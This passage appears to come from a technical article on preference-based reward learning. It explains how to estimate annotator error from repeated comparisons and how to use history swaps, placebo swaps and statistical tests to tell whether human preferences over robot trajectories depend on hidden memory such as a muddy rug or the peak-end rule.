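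Four answers to each comparison are enough to show whether the error rate differs between comparisons, but three are not. With three answers, the share of comparisons with a split is 1.5 times D on average, whatever the mix of error rates. With four, the share that split two against two depends on the mix. If D is 0.25, about 9% should split this way when every comparison has the same error rate, but about 19% should when the person is never wrong on half the comparisons and guesses at random on the other half.

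People can be accurate overall but inconsistent on some items. In *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012) analysed data from 39 people who judged whether strings of letters were Dutch words. Each block had 500 strings, and the 50th block repeated the first. People were right on 84% of the real words overall, but on words that occur fewer than ten times per million, their two answers matched only about half the time.

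Diependaele and colleagues used the double-pass method, a standard tool of psychophysics. The experimenter shows the same stimuli twice and records how often the person is right and how often the two answers match. The model assumes that each stimulus produces a fixed value in the observer's mind, that fresh noise is added at each showing, and that the answer depends on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Answers flip often when the fixed value is near the threshold and rarely when it is far away, so error rates vary from item to item without any further assumption. Accuracy and agreement together determine the strength of the signal and the size of the noise. Preferences can't be scored as right or wrong, so a learner who repeats trajectory comparisons can measure only agreement.

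### A schedule for the repeats

A workable schedule combines practices from several fields:

1. Pick most of the repeats at random, within groups of comparisons that are likely to be about equally hard.
2. Ask every comparison that contradicts the machine at least twice more.
3. Put at least a dozen other comparisons between two showings, and save some repeats for a session a few days later.
4. Swap left and right on half of the repeats.
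5. Add a few catch items, which show the same trajectory on both sides.
6. Don't show people their earlier answers, and don't comment on their consistency during the session.

For the first step, the returns predicted by the current machine are a poor guide to difficulty. The two-state machine predicts the same gap in return, x, for both wiping questions, although the person finds one hard and the other easy. Visible features of the clips, such as whether one ends in failure, are a safer guide.

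In the second step, the learner should estimate e from the new answers alone, because it selected those comparisons for their surprising original answers. Suppose the two-state machine is right and e is 0.1. Every contradiction is then a slip, so a new answer to the same comparison will differ from the original 90% of the time, and the estimator has no solution for that rate. The new answers will differ from each other 18% of the time.

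The new answers also help to settle the contradiction. Each one repeats the original, surprising answer with probability e if that answer was a fresh slip, and with probability 1 − e if it was the person's real preference. Each repeat therefore favours the real preference by (1 − e)/e to 1, which is 9 to 1 when e is 0.1 and 2.4 to 1 when e is 0.29. For the new answers to give odds of at least 100 to 1, repeats must outnumber reversals by three at an error rate of 0.1, four at 0.2 and six at 0.29. These odds apply only against fresh slips, because a persistent error would repeat as reliably as a real preference.

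#### Sides and catch items

Swapping sides allows the learner to detect a habit of favouring one of them. Let e_L be the error rate when the better trajectory is on the left, e_R the rate when it is on the right, and m the average of the two. If the better trajectory is equally often on each side, the disagreement rates are:

- same layout both times: 2m(1 − m) − (e_L − e_R)²/2
- sides swapped: 2m(1 − m) + (e_L − e_R)²/2

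Repeating a comparison in the same layout makes the person look too reliable, because a habit of clicking left produces the same answer twice, while swapping the layout makes them look too unreliable. If half the repeats are swapped, the two distortions cancel and the average disagreement gives the right value of m. The difference between the two disagreement rates is (e_L − e_R)².

*Robots in the City* (2026) reports both kinds of repeat, though for AI models rather than people. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, compared pictures with a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. It repeated its choice 81% of the time in the same layout and 74% with the sides swapped. By the formula, its error rate typically differed by about 26 percentage points between the two sides. The effect was mostly in close choices. When choosing between the delivery robot and the humanoid, the model repeated its choice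 93% of the time in both layouts, but between the delivery robot and no robot, the rate fell from 65% in the same layout to 52% with the sides swapped. Studies of human perception also allow for this kind of bias. For example, the model in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* accounts for people favouring the first or the second of two sounds.

If people can answer "equally good", someone who prefers one of the two identical clips in a catch item probably isn't watching closely. If they have to choose a clip, catch items measure side bias instead. A person without such a bias would pick the left clip on 16 or more of 20 catch items less than 1% of the time. The learner should leave catch items out of the estimate of e, since there is no preference for the person to get wrong.

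#### How long to wait and how many to ask

People may remember their earlier answer if a question is repeated soon, and may have changed their mind if it is repeated much later. Birnbaum's design handles this by asking each question twice in every block of about 50 questions, with many fillers between the two showings. About 50 other questions separate one block from the next. The buttons can also be swapped between the two showings, so that the same choice requires the opposite button. Birnbaum and Wan (2020) state in *MARTER* that the design assumes a reversal within a brief session is an error, while a reversal between sessions may be a real change of preference.

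Birnbaum reports that some people in earlier experiments on gambles reversed all 20 of their choices from one block to another. Independent fresh errors would produce that result less than once in a million tries. To measure such changes, let D be the rate of disagreement within a session and c the share of preferences that truly reverse between sessions. Disagreement between sessions is then D + c(1 − 2D), so asking twice in each session lets the learner solve for both the error rate e and c.

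To estimate e to within about 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the learner needs about 90 repeated comparisons if e is 0.1, 230 if it is 0.2 and 590 if it is 0.3. The number rises steeply because D hardly changes with e as e approaches one half. To estimate an average error rate, the learner makes the best use of its questions by asking many comparisons twice each. Asking the same comparison more than twice helps when the learner wants to know what the person prefers in that comparison.

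### How often people repeat their own choices

The most direct evidence on robot trajectories comes from *FARPLS* (2024), which tested a system for collecting preferences over videos. Forty-two people compared side-by-side videos of a robot arm picking up and placing objects. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats, with one repeat after the first 15 pairs and another after every 10 more. Agreement with earlier answers averaged 79% for the half who used a plain interface and 89% for the half whose interface highlighted key moments and unusual features and commented on their consistency.

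If every disagreement was a reversal, the estimator gives error rates of about 12% and 6%. These figures are rough because the system also had a score for ties, and a move from a preference to a tie is not a reversal. The study drew each repeat at random from all the pairs judged so far, so some could come soon after the original. The higher agreement in the second group doesn't show that people judged better. They may have seen more, tried harder to be consistent after the comments, or relied on the same highlighted feature each time, which would make fresh errors persistent.

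Ten repeats are also too few to measure one person's error rate. Someone who gives the same answer on 8 of 10 could have an error rate anywhere from 1% to 50%. But repeats take little time. The plain-interface group averaged 1,350 seconds for 115 comparisons, so the ten repeats took each person about two minutes.

The other recent studies concern text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to one of their own past questions, where one reply drew on stored information about them. (The title refers to this stored information, not to hidden memory.) Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had first called a reply "slightly" better, and in 34 of the 46 where they had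 called it "much" better. Because agreement was low for slight preferences, the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

| Study | Repeated comparisons | Agreement | Estimated e |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FARPLS*, plain interface | Robot videos, same session | 79% | 0.12 |
| *FARPLS*, with aids and feedback | Robot videos, same session | 89% | 0.06 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, all | Chatbot replies, three days later | 68.0% | 0.20 |
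| Same study, slight preferences | Chatbot replies, three days later | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| Same study, strong preferences | Chatbot replies, three days later | 73.9% | 0.15 |

The estimates for chatbot replies are uncertain, partly because the sample is small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the range for the overall error rate would run from about 0.12 to 0.31, and the 29 slight preferences are too few to rule out random answers in those cases. Each comparison was also repeated only once, after three days, so the data can't separate errors from changes of mind. The 68% agreement fits an error rate of 0.20 with no changes of mind, but it also fits an error rate of 0.10 if 22% of the preferences reversed during those three days.

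*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for laying out repeats, although it asked about the similarity of two texts rather than preferences. Each of eight annotators rated three pairs twice, with the two texts in reverse order the second time and at least 12 items in between. On a five-point scale, the two ratings were identical in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and they never differed by more than one point. Each annotator also rated two catch items with identical texts, and 46 of the 48 catch ratings were at the maximum. The estimator doesn't apply to these numbers, since a change from 3 to 4 is not a reversal. But they show that people can pass nearly every catch item and still change their ratings on a fifth to a third of ordinary repeats.

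In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases from PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies. In each case, the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases can't show how often people are inconsistent, because the researchers selected only cases with scores at least 15 points apart. Pairs of ratings by the same person on nearly identical material give a better indication, with 136 of 683 pairs, about 20%, differing by at least 15 points.

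### Stable bias and fresh variability

Repeats measure only the part of human error that varies from one showing to the next. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues tried to measure the size of that part. Participants saw a rapid sequence of tilted patterns, called cards, and judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. As when judging a trajectory, they had to combine a series of events into one judgement. In the third experiment, the researchers showed every sequence twice, at different times, without telling the participants.

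People often gave different answers to the same sequence, but they agreed with themselves more often than a model with only random variability predicted. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed about a third of the shortfall from ideal performance to stable biases (33% with two decks and 37% with three) and most of the rest to random variability in how people combined the evidence. These are shares of variance, not of an error rate, so a learner can't correct its estimate of e just by increasing it by half. But if trajectory judgements are at all similar, an estimate from repeats misses a substantial part of the error.

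The researchers also repeated some sequences with the cards in a different order. The order didn't affect the right answer, but agreement fell because people gave more weight to the later cards. The answer key showed that this was a bias. Trajectory comparisons have no answer key, so a person who gives more weight to late events might be making an error or expressing a real preference about order.

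The same experiments suggest that most fresh errors arise when people interpret and combine the cards, rather than when they see them or select a response. By the model's estimate, that step accounted for 89% and 96% of the variability in choices in the first two experiments. Birnbaum also thinks people are more likely to misread or misremember a problem than to press the wrong button. If so, an "undo" button would prevent few errors.

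### When the second answer is not a fresh one

The estimator needs two independent answers to a question on which the person has a preference. But the person may remember the first answer, vary the answers on purpose, or have no settled preference.

#### Remembering the first answer

If people copy their earlier answer on a fraction r of the repeats, the disagreement rate D falls to (1 − r) × 2e(1 − e). With a true error rate e of 0.20 and half of the answers copied, D is 0.16 and the estimated error rate is 0.09. The learner would be too confident that a contradiction is real.

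When people copy their earlier answers, agreement declines as the gap between showings grows. Real changes of mind can produce the same decline, but someone who changes their mind about mud tends to change their answers to many comparisons involving mud together. The errors that appear when copying stops occur one at a time on unrelated comparisons.

The remedy is to make the first answer hard to remember. The double-pass study of word recognition used an unusually long gap, with several weeks and more than 20,000 other judgements between the two showings for most participants. Laboratory gaps are typically much shorter. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* describes blocks of 25 trials followed by the same 25 in a new random order. That gap may be long enough for patches of visual noise, which look alike, but a clip of a robot knocking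 over a cup is much easier to remember. For trajectories, the learner can try several gaps and use the shortest one beyond which agreement stops falling.

#### Varying the answer on purpose

Some people deliberately give different answers to the same question. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people the same questions several times. Some repeats were far apart, as in most experiments, and others came in a row, after participants had been told that each question would be repeated. A large majority varied their answers in both settings, and those who did so in one tended to do so in the other. Forgetting can't easily explain why someone answers the same question differently twice in a row. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) interprets these results as an explicit choice to report different answers.

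A later survey by the same two economists, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), finds a desire to randomise in choices about lotteries, money for other people and rewards at different times. Nobody in these experiments judged trajectories, and the motives may not carry over. A person can spread risk by splitting their choices between lotteries, while someone teaching a robot might split their answers to signal that two trajectories are almost equally good.

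To detect this, the learner can announce a few comparisons as repeats and ask each one three times in a row. The person should rarely slip on these, so if their answers vary about as much as on spaced, unannounced repeats, they are probably varying them on purpose. A disagreement rate above one half is an even clearer sign, because no error rate can produce it. For example, a person who always splits three answers two to one disagrees with themselves on two-thirds of the pairs.

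An "equally good" button lets people report a near tie. The learner can also ask them to answer each comparison as if it were the only one that counted. If people still randomise, someone who picks c d over c w d in 70% of answers may be reporting a weak preference, in which case calling the other 30% errors would overstate how careless they are.

#### Having no settled preference

A person may also answer only because they were asked, without caring which trajectory is better. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They classified 25 of their 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, including the ratings of the reply to "Hello", and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, a person scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye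 is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Similarly, a person judging a fast but untidy trajectory may think first of speed and then of tidiness.

When a person has a non-attitude on a comparison, their answers to it split about evenly however much time passes between repeats, while their answers to other comparisons stay consistent. Catch items don't detect non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. A constructed preference may be steadier within a session, while the same consideration is still on the person's mind, and may change when different wording brings up another consideration.

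Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and improving the question when preferences are constructed. For trajectories, that could mean allowing "no preference" as an answer, or telling people whether to judge speed, tidiness or the result as a whole. The learner should exclude comparisons whose repeated answers split evenly when it estimates error rates, since random answers to those comparisons don't show how often the person misjudges trajectories they care about.

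An even split on one exact comparison also gives the learner no reason to add a state, because no amount of memory lets a machine fit opposite answers to the same comparison. By the Bradley–Terry figures above, a person with hidden memory of mud would instead choose r c w d over r c d about 99% of the time and c d over c w d about 73% of the time.

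## Changing the history while keeping the choice the same

Repeating a comparison can establish that the person really prefers r c w d to r c d. To find out whether the rug affects this preference, the learner has to change the history while keeping the choice the same. A history swap does this by asking the person to choose between the same two continuations after two different histories. The coffee answers already form a history swap, since the person chose d over w d after c, but w d over d after r c.

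The person has to see the history as well as the continuations. A learner that shows only the last second or two of each trajectory will never find this kind of memory, because the rug crossing happened before the clip began.

### Why the shared history cancels

Suppose a history h takes the machine to state u. Write G_u(x) for the return the machine gives out while reading the continuation x from state u, and |h| for the number of labels in h. The return of the whole trajectory is

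G(hx) = G(h) + γ^|h| · G_u(x),

with γ = 1 if there is no discounting. Both trajectories in the comparison start with h, so G(h) cancels:

G(hx) − G(hy) = γ^|h| · (G_u(x) − G_u(y)).

The factor in front is positive, so the history affects which continuation is better only through the state u. If two histories lead to the same state, the person should make the same choice after both, apart from mistakes.

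A reversal, in which the majority choice changes between the two histories, is evidence against every machine that sends both histories to the same state, whatever its rewards. The argument also works if the person judges a trajectory by the machine's final output, since the final state depends only on u and the continuation.

Automaton theory has a simpler version of this test. A distinguishing continuation of two histories is a string that, when added to each, puts one in the language but not the other. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957, the smallest automaton for a language has exactly one state for each group of histories that no continuation can distinguish. The REMAP algorithm of Hsiung and colleagues uses distinguishing continuations, and it separated c from r c with the single continuation d.

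When rewards are summed, one continuation isn't enough to show memory. Suppose the two-state machine, which records coffee but not mud, subtracts 6 for each rug crossing. It then gives c d a return of 10 and r c d a return of 4, as the four-state machine does. The person's preference for c d over r c d is therefore no evidence of memory, because the machine can subtract the 6 when the crossing happens without keeping a record of it. A second continuation removes this ambiguity. The penalty applies equally to r c d and r c w d, so it can't explain why the person wants the robot to wipe its feet after one history and not after the other.

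Swaps also give a minimum size for the machine. If, for every pair among n histories, some swap between the two reverses the preference, the machine needs at least n states, one for each history.

### Memoryless preferences

Decision theorists have studied the same condition as an axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call preferences memoryless if putting the same past in front of two possible futures never changes which future is better. They compare this condition with stationarity, a condition on preferences over time that the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1960. Their example of a violation is in effect a history swap that reverses the preference. An agent can reach the same place by two routes, and which way it prefers to go next depends on the route it took.

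They add this axiom to the four standard axioms of expected utility and prove that the value of a trajectory must then have the form

u(tτ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ),

where t is the next step, τ is everything after it, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. A past event can therefore strengthen or weaken a later preference without any memory being involved, but it can't reverse one. Ordinary summed reward, in which every multiplier is 1, requires a stronger axiom that they call additivity.

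*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) derives nearly the same result from a single axiom, with a discount factor for each step. The factor can be zero, as when a step ends the task and nothing afterwards matters. In that case, a history can reduce a strong preference to indifference but can't reverse it.

They also describe goals that violate their axiom. Someone might want a robot to act differently in two places, without minding which action goes where, so the better action in the second place is whichever one the robot didn't take in the first. Or a robot might receive a payment of 0 or 1 by chance and then choose a second payment of 0 or 1. If its designer cares much more about a steady total than a high one, the robot should choose the payment it didn't get the first time. Both goals would produce a reversal in a history swap.

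In these papers, "state" means what the agent can observe now. For a learner with a reward machine, it should also include the machine's state, and the axiom then means that the machine's state records enough of the past. When the axiom fails, both papers suggest adding information about the past to the state.

### How many answers a swap needs

A single answer after each history is weak evidence. If the person has no hidden memory and errs with probability e each time, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If the history reverses the preference, they differ with probability (1 − e)² + e², since this happens when both answers are correct or both are mistakes.

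| Error rate e | Contradiction without memory | Contradiction with a reversed preference | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| 0.10 | 18% | 82% | 4.6 |
| 0.20 | 32% | 68% | 2.1 |
| 0.29 | 41% | 59% | 1.4 |

Suppose one swap in ten involves real memory. At an error rate e of 0.20, a contradiction raises the probability of memory from 10% to only 19%, so a mistake is still the much more likely explanation. At an error rate of 0.05, it raises the probability to 51%. The learner should therefore estimate e from repeated comparisons before treating a contradiction as strong evidence of memory.

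A contradiction is stronger evidence of hidden memory if the learner predicted its direction in advance. If the learner suspects mud, it expects d after c, and w d after r c. Only half of accidental contradictions will go that way. The ratio for a contradiction in the predicted direction is (1 − e)/e, which is 4 at an error rate of 0.20 and 19 at 0.05.

More answers make it easier to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose the learner collects 20 answers after each history, and the person chooses d in 16 of 20 after c but in only 6 of 20 after r c. The standard test for a difference between two proportions divides the observed difference, 0.5, by its standard error assuming no real difference, about 0.157, which gives z ≈ 3.2. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 0.15% of the time.

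To plan a swap, let p₁ and p₂ be the true probabilities of choosing d after the two histories, and p̄ their average. For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time, the number of answers needed after each history is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Chance of d after c | Chance of d after r c | Answers per history |
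|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | about 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | about 24 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | about 97 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | about 80 |

The calculation assumes independent answers, but people would soon recognise the same pair of clips if they saw it 20 times. The learner can film the same events in different rooms or from different starting points, which varies the clips but keeps the labels the same. This also prevents a persistent error about one clip from deciding the result. The questions about the two histories should be asked in random order, with other comparisons in between, because someone who sees both halves of a swap in a row may try to be consistent or may guess the purpose of the questions.

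### Reversals and weaker preferences

The change in the last row of the table, where the share of choices for d falls from 80% to 60%, takes a lot of data to detect and is hard to interpret. A longer or busier history gives the person more to follow. If that raises the error rate from 0.2 to 0.4, the choices change in this way even though the preference stays the same. Discounting has a similar effect. With the four-state returns and the Bradley–Terry rule, the person chooses d over w d 73% of the time after c. If γ is 0.9 and the history is ten labels longer, a person with the same preference chooses d only 59% of the time.

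These effects can all move the rate toward 50% but not past it, because a person who can't follow the clip at all is guessing, and guesses split evenly. To get from 80% to 30% without memory, the person would have to be wrong more often than right after one of the histories. Ordinary carelessness doesn't produce that, but it can happen if, for instance, they systematically misread clips with a rug in them, or if the two histories differ in something the labels leave out.

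Claiming a reversal takes more data than claiming a difference, because each majority has to be convincing by itself. In the example above, 16 of 20 is convincing, because coin flips would give 16 or more only 0.6% of the time. The 6 of 20 after mud is less convincing, because coin flips would give 6 or fewer about 5.8% of the time. The learner can therefore be confident that mud matters and still not be quite sure that most answers after mud favour wiping. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, 23 answers per history give an 86% chance of establishing both majorities, each at the 5% level. This requires at least 16 of 23 answers for d after c and at most 7 of 23 after r c.

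The learner can often choose the continuations so that memory shows up as a reversed preference. The alternative should be worth less than the first continuation after one history and more after the other. Under the four-state returns, delivering the coffee at once is worth 10 with clean feet and 4 with muddy ones, while wiping first and then delivering is worth 9 in both cases, so the preference reverses. If the learner had instead offered stopping, which is worth 0, as the alternative, the person would have chosen delivery more than 98% of the time after either history, and the effect of the mud would have been almost invisible. If no suitable alternative exists, the learner can make one by adding a small penalty or bonus, such as a detour, to one of the continuations.

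The history also has to end before the outcome is settled. Shehab and colleagues give a block-stacking example in which a robot should reach one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it earns a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets 0.2 and then nothing more. Either way, its later actions make no difference, so it acts at random, and you can't tell from its behaviour which history it had. Their method found more than 1,000 machines with up to four states that fitted this behaviour. Similarly, a swap that starts after the coffee has arrived can't reveal a concern about muddy deliveries.

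A preference that only weakens can still be useful evidence. The learner can add a control choice unrelated to mud that the person also gets "right" about 80% of the time after c. If the rug crossing just makes the clip harder to follow, the control choice should weaken too. If only the choice about wiping weakens, memory is more likely. The two choices must be about equally hard, because an easy choice would stay near 100% even if the person were somewhat confused.

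### Choosing which histories to compare

The histories c and r c differ in length as well as in whether the robot's feet are muddy. A better pair is w c and r c, which have the same length and both end with coffee in hand. To test whether order matters, the learner can use r w c and w r c. These contain the same events, but wiping cleans the robot's feet only if it comes after the rug.

The tasks that Early and colleagues built for their simulated judge are useful patterns for other kinds of memory. Besides the Key and Charger tasks, they include a Timer task, in which a treasure zone costs the agent 1 for every step spent inside it during the first 50 steps and earns 1 per step afterwards. Each one suggests a swap:

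| What the person may remember | Two histories | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A single event (Key) | Passing through the key zone, or just beside it | Enter the treasure zone, or take a small certain reward |
| Elapsed time (Timer) | Waiting 10 steps, or 60 | Spend ten steps inside the treasure zone, or outside it |
| An accumulated amount (Charger) | A short charge, or a full one | Go to the treasure, or charge for longer first |
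| Order (coffee) | r w c, or w r c | d, or w d |

The Key swap includes a small certain reward because the treasure is worth nothing without the key. If that reward were removed, entering the zone without the key would be worth the same as staying out, so the preference would become a tie instead of reversing.

For time and amounts, one reversal shows only that the choice changes somewhere between the two histories. The learner can find where by repeatedly halving the interval. If the choice differs between 10 and 60 steps, it tries 35 next, and about six swaps locate the Timer's change to within a step. In a fourth task, Moving, the treasure zone moves left and right at constant speed, so the best direction depends on time in a repeating pattern. Two waiting times that differ by a full cycle would produce the same choice, and the learner might wrongly conclude that time doesn't matter. Trying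 several unequal gaps between waiting times guards against this.

Even when a preference reverses because of a count, a small machine may still be unable to represent it. The Timer task needs a chain of about 50 states just to count the steps, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that no reward machine can count without limit.

When the learner has many candidate machines, it can choose the swap that divides them best. Shehab and colleagues do this for a learner that watches an agent act. Their algorithm collects pairs of histories that end in the same place and, for each pair, counts how many candidate machines send both histories to one state and how many send them to different states. It first queries the pairs closest to an even split. In a task where a robot patrols four rooms in a fixed order, the algorithm started from 1,152 candidates. When it scored pairs with a sample of 200 machines,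 it recovered the right machine, up to the names of the states, in 96.6% of 30 trials once the histories were 13 steps long. When pairs were chosen at random, an average of 378 candidates remained at that length.

The method takes the agent's choice probabilities as known, so one query is enough to show whether the behaviour differs. With a human judge, each query becomes a swap with perhaps 20 answers for each history, so it matters more to choose the histories well. Some swaps will also give the wrong result, so the learner should lower the weight of the candidates that a swap counts against instead of deleting them.

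### Placebo swaps and false alarms

A placebo swap uses two histories that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. For the coffee robot, w c and w w c are a suitable pair, since clean feet stay clean whether the robot wipes them once or twice. The second history is one label longer than the first, just as r c is one label longer than c, so the extra length should affect both swaps in about the same way.

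Placebo swaps let the learner check for false alarms without relying on a formula for human error. Suppose it runs 19 placebo swaps and one mud swap, and the mud swap shows the biggest difference. If mud were no different from the placebos, that would happen one time in 20. When a placebo produces a clear reversal, the learner should look at the clips before dismissing it as noise. The person may care about something nobody thought of, such as a robot wasting time wiping feet that are already clean.

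Another useful swap is one that should certainly reverse the person's preference. At the start of the day, they should prefer c d to d, because a delivery without coffee is pointless. After the history c, they should prefer d to c d, because a second trip for coffee wastes time. A person who gives the same answer in both cases probably isn't paying attention to the history, so their answers to the other swaps can't show that memory is absent.

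Testing many histories raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent swaps tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% even if the person has no hidden memory. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of swaps, so with 20 swaps each p-value must be 0.25% or lower. The result of 16 of 20 against 6 of 20 would still pass. Holm's method is slightly less strict and protects against false alarms just as well. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 20, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

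The correction roughly doubles the cost. Detecting 0.8 against 0.2 now takes about 19 answers per history instead of 10, or 760 answers for all 20 swaps. A learner can save most of these by working in two stages:

1. Ask for four answers after each history, 160 in all, and keep the swaps in which the two counts differ by at least two. At an error rate of 0.20, this keeps about 80% of real reversals and 17% of the swaps without memory.
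2. Collect new answers for the swaps that remain, and correct only for their number.

If one of the 20 swaps really reverses the preference, about four swaps will reach the second stage, for a total of roughly 270 answers. But the learner now detects a real reversal about 64% of the time instead of 80%. The first-stage answers must not count in the second stage, because the learner kept those swaps for looking unusual. For the same reason, the contradiction that first raised the suspicion of memory shouldn't count either.

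### Finding the event that matters

A reversal between two long histories shows that something in them matters but not what. Suppose the robot has wiped its feet, delivered one coffee, crossed the rug and taken another coffee, so the history is w c d r c. The person now prefers w d to d, although they prefer d after c alone. The learner can delete one event at a time and ask again:

- Without the w, c d r c still leads to w d.
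- Without the first c, w d r c still leads to w d.
- Without the first d, w c r c still leads to w d.
- Without the r, w c d c leads to d.

The rug crossing is therefore the event that the machine fails to record. The learner keeps the last c because deleting it would change the machine's state from "coffee" to "no coffee", and the person's choice might then change because of something the machine already records.

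Deleting one event at a time can miss the effect of an event that occurs twice. In the history r r c, either crossing is enough to muddy the robot's feet, so deleting one makes no difference. The learner then has to delete all events of the same kind together. One event can also cancel the effect of another. After r w c the person prefers d, and deleting w switches the choice to w d, which might suggest that the person dislikes wiping. Deleting r as well restores d, which shows that the wipe only mattered because of the mud.

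Replacing an event is often better than deleting it. A robot that can't cross the rug may need a detour to reach the coffee, and a clip shortened by a deletion is easier to judge. Replacing the crossing with a walk of the same length over bare floor avoids both problems. If the history is long and only one event seems to matter, the learner can replace half of the remaining candidates at a time, which takes about four swaps for 16 events instead of 16.

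### Peaks and endings

Hidden memory can also come from how the person sums up what they have seen, rather than from a fact about the robot, such as mud. The best-known example is the peak-end rule, by which people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *From Experience to Memory* describes the first explicit test, in 1993. People watched short, plotless film clips and moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant each moment felt, then rated each clip as a whole. The most extreme moment and the final moments together predicted the overall rating best.

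*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes another early experiment that comes close to a history swap. People held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they later chose which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one. If the 60 seconds are the history, the choice is between stopping and 30 more seconds of milder pain. Presumably nobody would choose those 30 seconds on their own over nothing, so the history reverses the preference. A memoryless sum can't produce this reversal, because a step with a negative reward lowers the total whatever came before it.

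A finite machine can follow the peak-end rule by storing only the worst level so far and the current level. With five levels of discomfort, this takes 15 states, since the current level can't be worse than the worst so far. The machine doesn't need to count seconds, and *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* explains that the length of an experience has little influence on how people judge it later. An exact average over time would be much harder to represent, because the machine would have to keep a running total and a count that can both grow without limit.

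The psychological evidence for the peak-end effect is generally strong. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the existing studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a large effect that held across the conditions they examined and was stronger than the effects of an experience's duration or beginning.

It is less clear that the rule applies to someone watching a robot. The classic demonstrations involve strong feelings, such as the pain of holding a hand in cold water. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* notes that the evidence for the rule is weaker in everyday life. In one study it cites, which used three national samples, people's average feeling over a day, weighted by duration, best predicted how they judged the day, and how the day ended hardly mattered. Watching a clip of a robot delivering coffee is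 probably more like an ordinary day than like the classic demonstrations.

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, warn that people who watch trajectories as videos may give too much weight to the later parts and the most intense moments. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) builds a related assumption into a learner, that a robot's behaviour looks better and better up to some peak and then gets worse until a person steps in to correct it.

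Swapping the order of earlier events can test for the peak-end rule. Suppose a robot drops a tray and bumps into a chair, in either order, and the choice is between stopping there and bumping into one more chair. If the tray came last, a person following the rule will prefer the extra bump, because it gives the clip a milder ending. If the chair came last, the extra bump doesn't make the ending any milder. A person who adds up the damage will prefer to stop in both cases.

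The learner can also check whether the rug's effect on the coffee choice is of this kind by adding uneventful steps between the crossing and the coffee. Mud stays on the robot's feet however far it walks over bare floor, so a person who cares about mud should still want the robot to wipe them. If the preference for wiping weakens as more steps are added, the person is more likely to be reacting to how recently the robot crossed the rug. In that case, a state that switches on at the rug and stays on until the next wipe would be the wrong one to add.

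## Other causes that look like hidden memory

Suppose a person chooses d after c but w d after r c, and the learner has enough answers to rule out chance. The two-state machine is then wrong, but it may not need more memory. The person may be reacting to something visible in the final scene, or may have changed between the two sets of questions. Adding a state for mud would fit the answers whatever the cause, so a good fit doesn't show whether the robot should act on that state.

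### Labels that are too coarse

Even the muddy rug is a doubtful example of memory. If the clip shows dirty feet at the moment of choice, someone who missed the rug crossing would also want the robot to wipe its feet. That preference depends only on what is visible. The learner needs the history because its labels include crossing the rug but not dirty feet.

In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) define a similar problem for numerical rewards. A reward conflict is a pair of steps with the same recorded state, action and next state but different rewards. A learner can remove the conflict by recording more detail about the state or by adding memory, and their method adds memory. It starts with two machine states and tries to assign every step to one of them so that no conflict remains. If it can't, it adds a third machine state and tries again. In the coffee example, this method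 would add memory in place of the missing label, because the rug crossing perfectly predicts the dirty feet.

The prediction fails if mud can also arrive in a way that the labels don't record, such as on a visitor's boots. In that case, opposite choices that remain stable after identical label strings are evidence of a missing label.

To separate the two explanations, the learner should match the final scenes exactly. In a simulator, it can combine each history with each final scene, which gives four versions of the question. The learner should add a label if the choice depends on the scene, and memory if the choice depends on the history. An easier test is to show only what comes after the history. If the person still makes opposite choices, the scene alone can explain the reversal.

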